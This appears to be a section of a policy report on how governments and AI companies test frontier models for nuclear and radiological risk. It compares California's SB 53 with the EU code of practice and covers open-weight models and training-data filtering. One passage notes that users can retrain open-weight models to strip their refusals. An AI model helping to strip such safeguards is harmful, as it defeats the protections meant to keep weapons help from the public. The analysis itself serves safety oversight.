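In October 2024, President Biden gave the US Energy Department 120 days to begin developing "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department, acting mainly through NNSA, was to build systems for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. It was also to write automated evaluations and update them regularly. Automated evaluations would have removed much of the delay in the early work on Claude, because a computer can run a fixed set of secret questions on a new model within hours. It is not publicly known how much of the plan the department completed after the change of president.

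The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has a broader role. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

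The announcement did not mention nuclear weapons, but CAISI can draw on TRAINS, a government task force that includes the Energy Department and covered nuclear and radiological security when it began in 2024. The government could therefore test Gemini for nuclear risk before Google releases it. It is not publicly known whether it has done so.

More recent federal efforts have concentrated on hacking. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, which determines whether the government asks for up to 30 days' early access. A model that was excellent at nuclear engineering but poor at hacking would not qualify. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests, and *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that these would also measure hacking.

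Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies before and after release. Its published work on weapons covers chemistry and biology. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on those subjects and another on cyber security, but none on nuclear risk. The institute could get help from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, and would have good reasons not to publicise it.

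### What the law requires

Testing by these governments is largely voluntary, but California and the European Union impose some legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

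| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| CBRN risk | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors |
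| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess the risk, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Who gets the results | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office, in a detailed report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

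SB 53 places its most extensive requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require any particular test for nuclear risks. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own rules. It can leave out sensitive details if publishing them would threaten public safety or national security.

The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could be difficult to apply to nuclear weapons, because if a model combined facts from 50 public documents into a useful explanation, a company could argue that all of it was already public. The US government rejected much the same argument in the *Progressive* case.

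The EU's definition of CBRN risk is broader, because it covers accidents as well as attacks, and materials as well as weapons, which matters for the security of nuclear sites. Experts who advised the Frontier Model Forum said the most severe outcomes were the theft of material that someone could use in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a great deal of radiation from a nuclear facility. Sabotage involves no weapon in the ordinary sense, so it fits the EU's wording better than California's. SB 53 might still cover it as a cyber attack if an AI model carried it out with little human supervision.

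The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The duties will be hard to enforce in the nuclear field because the Commission has no weapons laboratory and an American company could not lawfully send it a report containing Restricted Data. The code also excuses a company that has searched for qualified outside evaluators and found none, which is more likely with nuclear weapons than with cyber security.

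### Company testers and government testers

Government testers have access to secrets, so they can ask the real questions, whereas a company has to use proxies and hope that these measure the same skills. But many useful tests need no weapons secrets. The forum suggests that AI companies can avoid much of the problem by concentrating on the security of nuclear sites and materials, though some information about site security is sensitive too. Its experts were worried that AI could combine public facts to find weaknesses, or help an attacker plan an attack or deceive staff. A company could test for all of these with an invented factory unrelated to nuclear power.

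Governments are more independent in one respect, because they do not profit when a model goes on sale. But they are also customers, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem. The dispute with Anthropic also gives companies reason to fear that a government might use a bad test result against them in an unrelated argument.

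The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes another weakness in the hacking assessment. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have the necessary clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are all such centres and are the obvious candidates for nuclear risk. But because NNSA funds all three, they would be less independent of the government than of Google.

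Companies can test their models faster than governments can. Google's experts can test each version of Gemini during development and discuss the results with the engineers. Government testing requires a secure copy of the model and staff with clearances who have time to use it. Automated tests would help, but people would still have to investigate surprising results.

Neither AI companies nor governments are very open about their testing. Google publishes qualitative conclusions about nuclear risk, Anthropic does not publish NNSA's results, and CAISI has not published most of its evaluations. A government could safely disclose more, including which models it has tested for nuclear risk, whether it tested them before release, and whether any crossed a threshold, without describing the test questions.

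The best arrangement is probably for company experts to write the threat models, run the proxy tests and watch for suspicious users, while a government laboratory runs a secret test before each major release and tells the company whether the model passed. Google DeepMind could do this because it has both the CAISI agreement and its own nuclear recruits. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company should keep some in-house nuclear expertise in case the government stops cooperating.

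### Smaller laboratories and open-weight models

A small laboratory may not be able to afford even one nuclear specialist, and government testers are likely to give priority to the largest developers. Such a laboratory can base its safety framework on a free template from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but it would still need someone to test its model. The template draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and METR warns that it is not state of the art and does not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

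The forum plans to develop shared threat models and tests for nuclear risks that use no classified information. These would be more useful to small laboratories if the forum made them available to companies outside its membership. A shared classifier could also help, because a laboratory could benefit from its warnings without knowing why NNSA considered a phrase suspicious.

None of this works well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor conversations or close accounts. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a test of the model as released would understate the risk. If OpenAI intends to release a model's weights, it proposes in its Preparedness Framework to retrain the model as an attacker might and then test it. But this commitment covers only biology, chemistry and cyber security, because OpenAI does not track nuclear risk.

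Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed documents about hazardous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after substantial retraining and was not noticeably worse at other tasks. However, it could still use the information if it was supplied in a prompt. The Frontier Model Forum lists filtering as a possible nuclear safeguard but considers its effectiveness an open question. Filtering would probably work better for the layouts of nuclear sites than for physics, because a model trained without any text about neutrons would be useless to reactor engineers.

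The laws still apply to open-weight models. SB 53 makes no exception for them, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk. But regulators can only penalise the developer; they cannot recall published weights. Developers therefore need to test for nuclear risks before they publish. After that, the remaining protection is mostly physical, which strengthens the forum's case for spending more on securing nuclear material.
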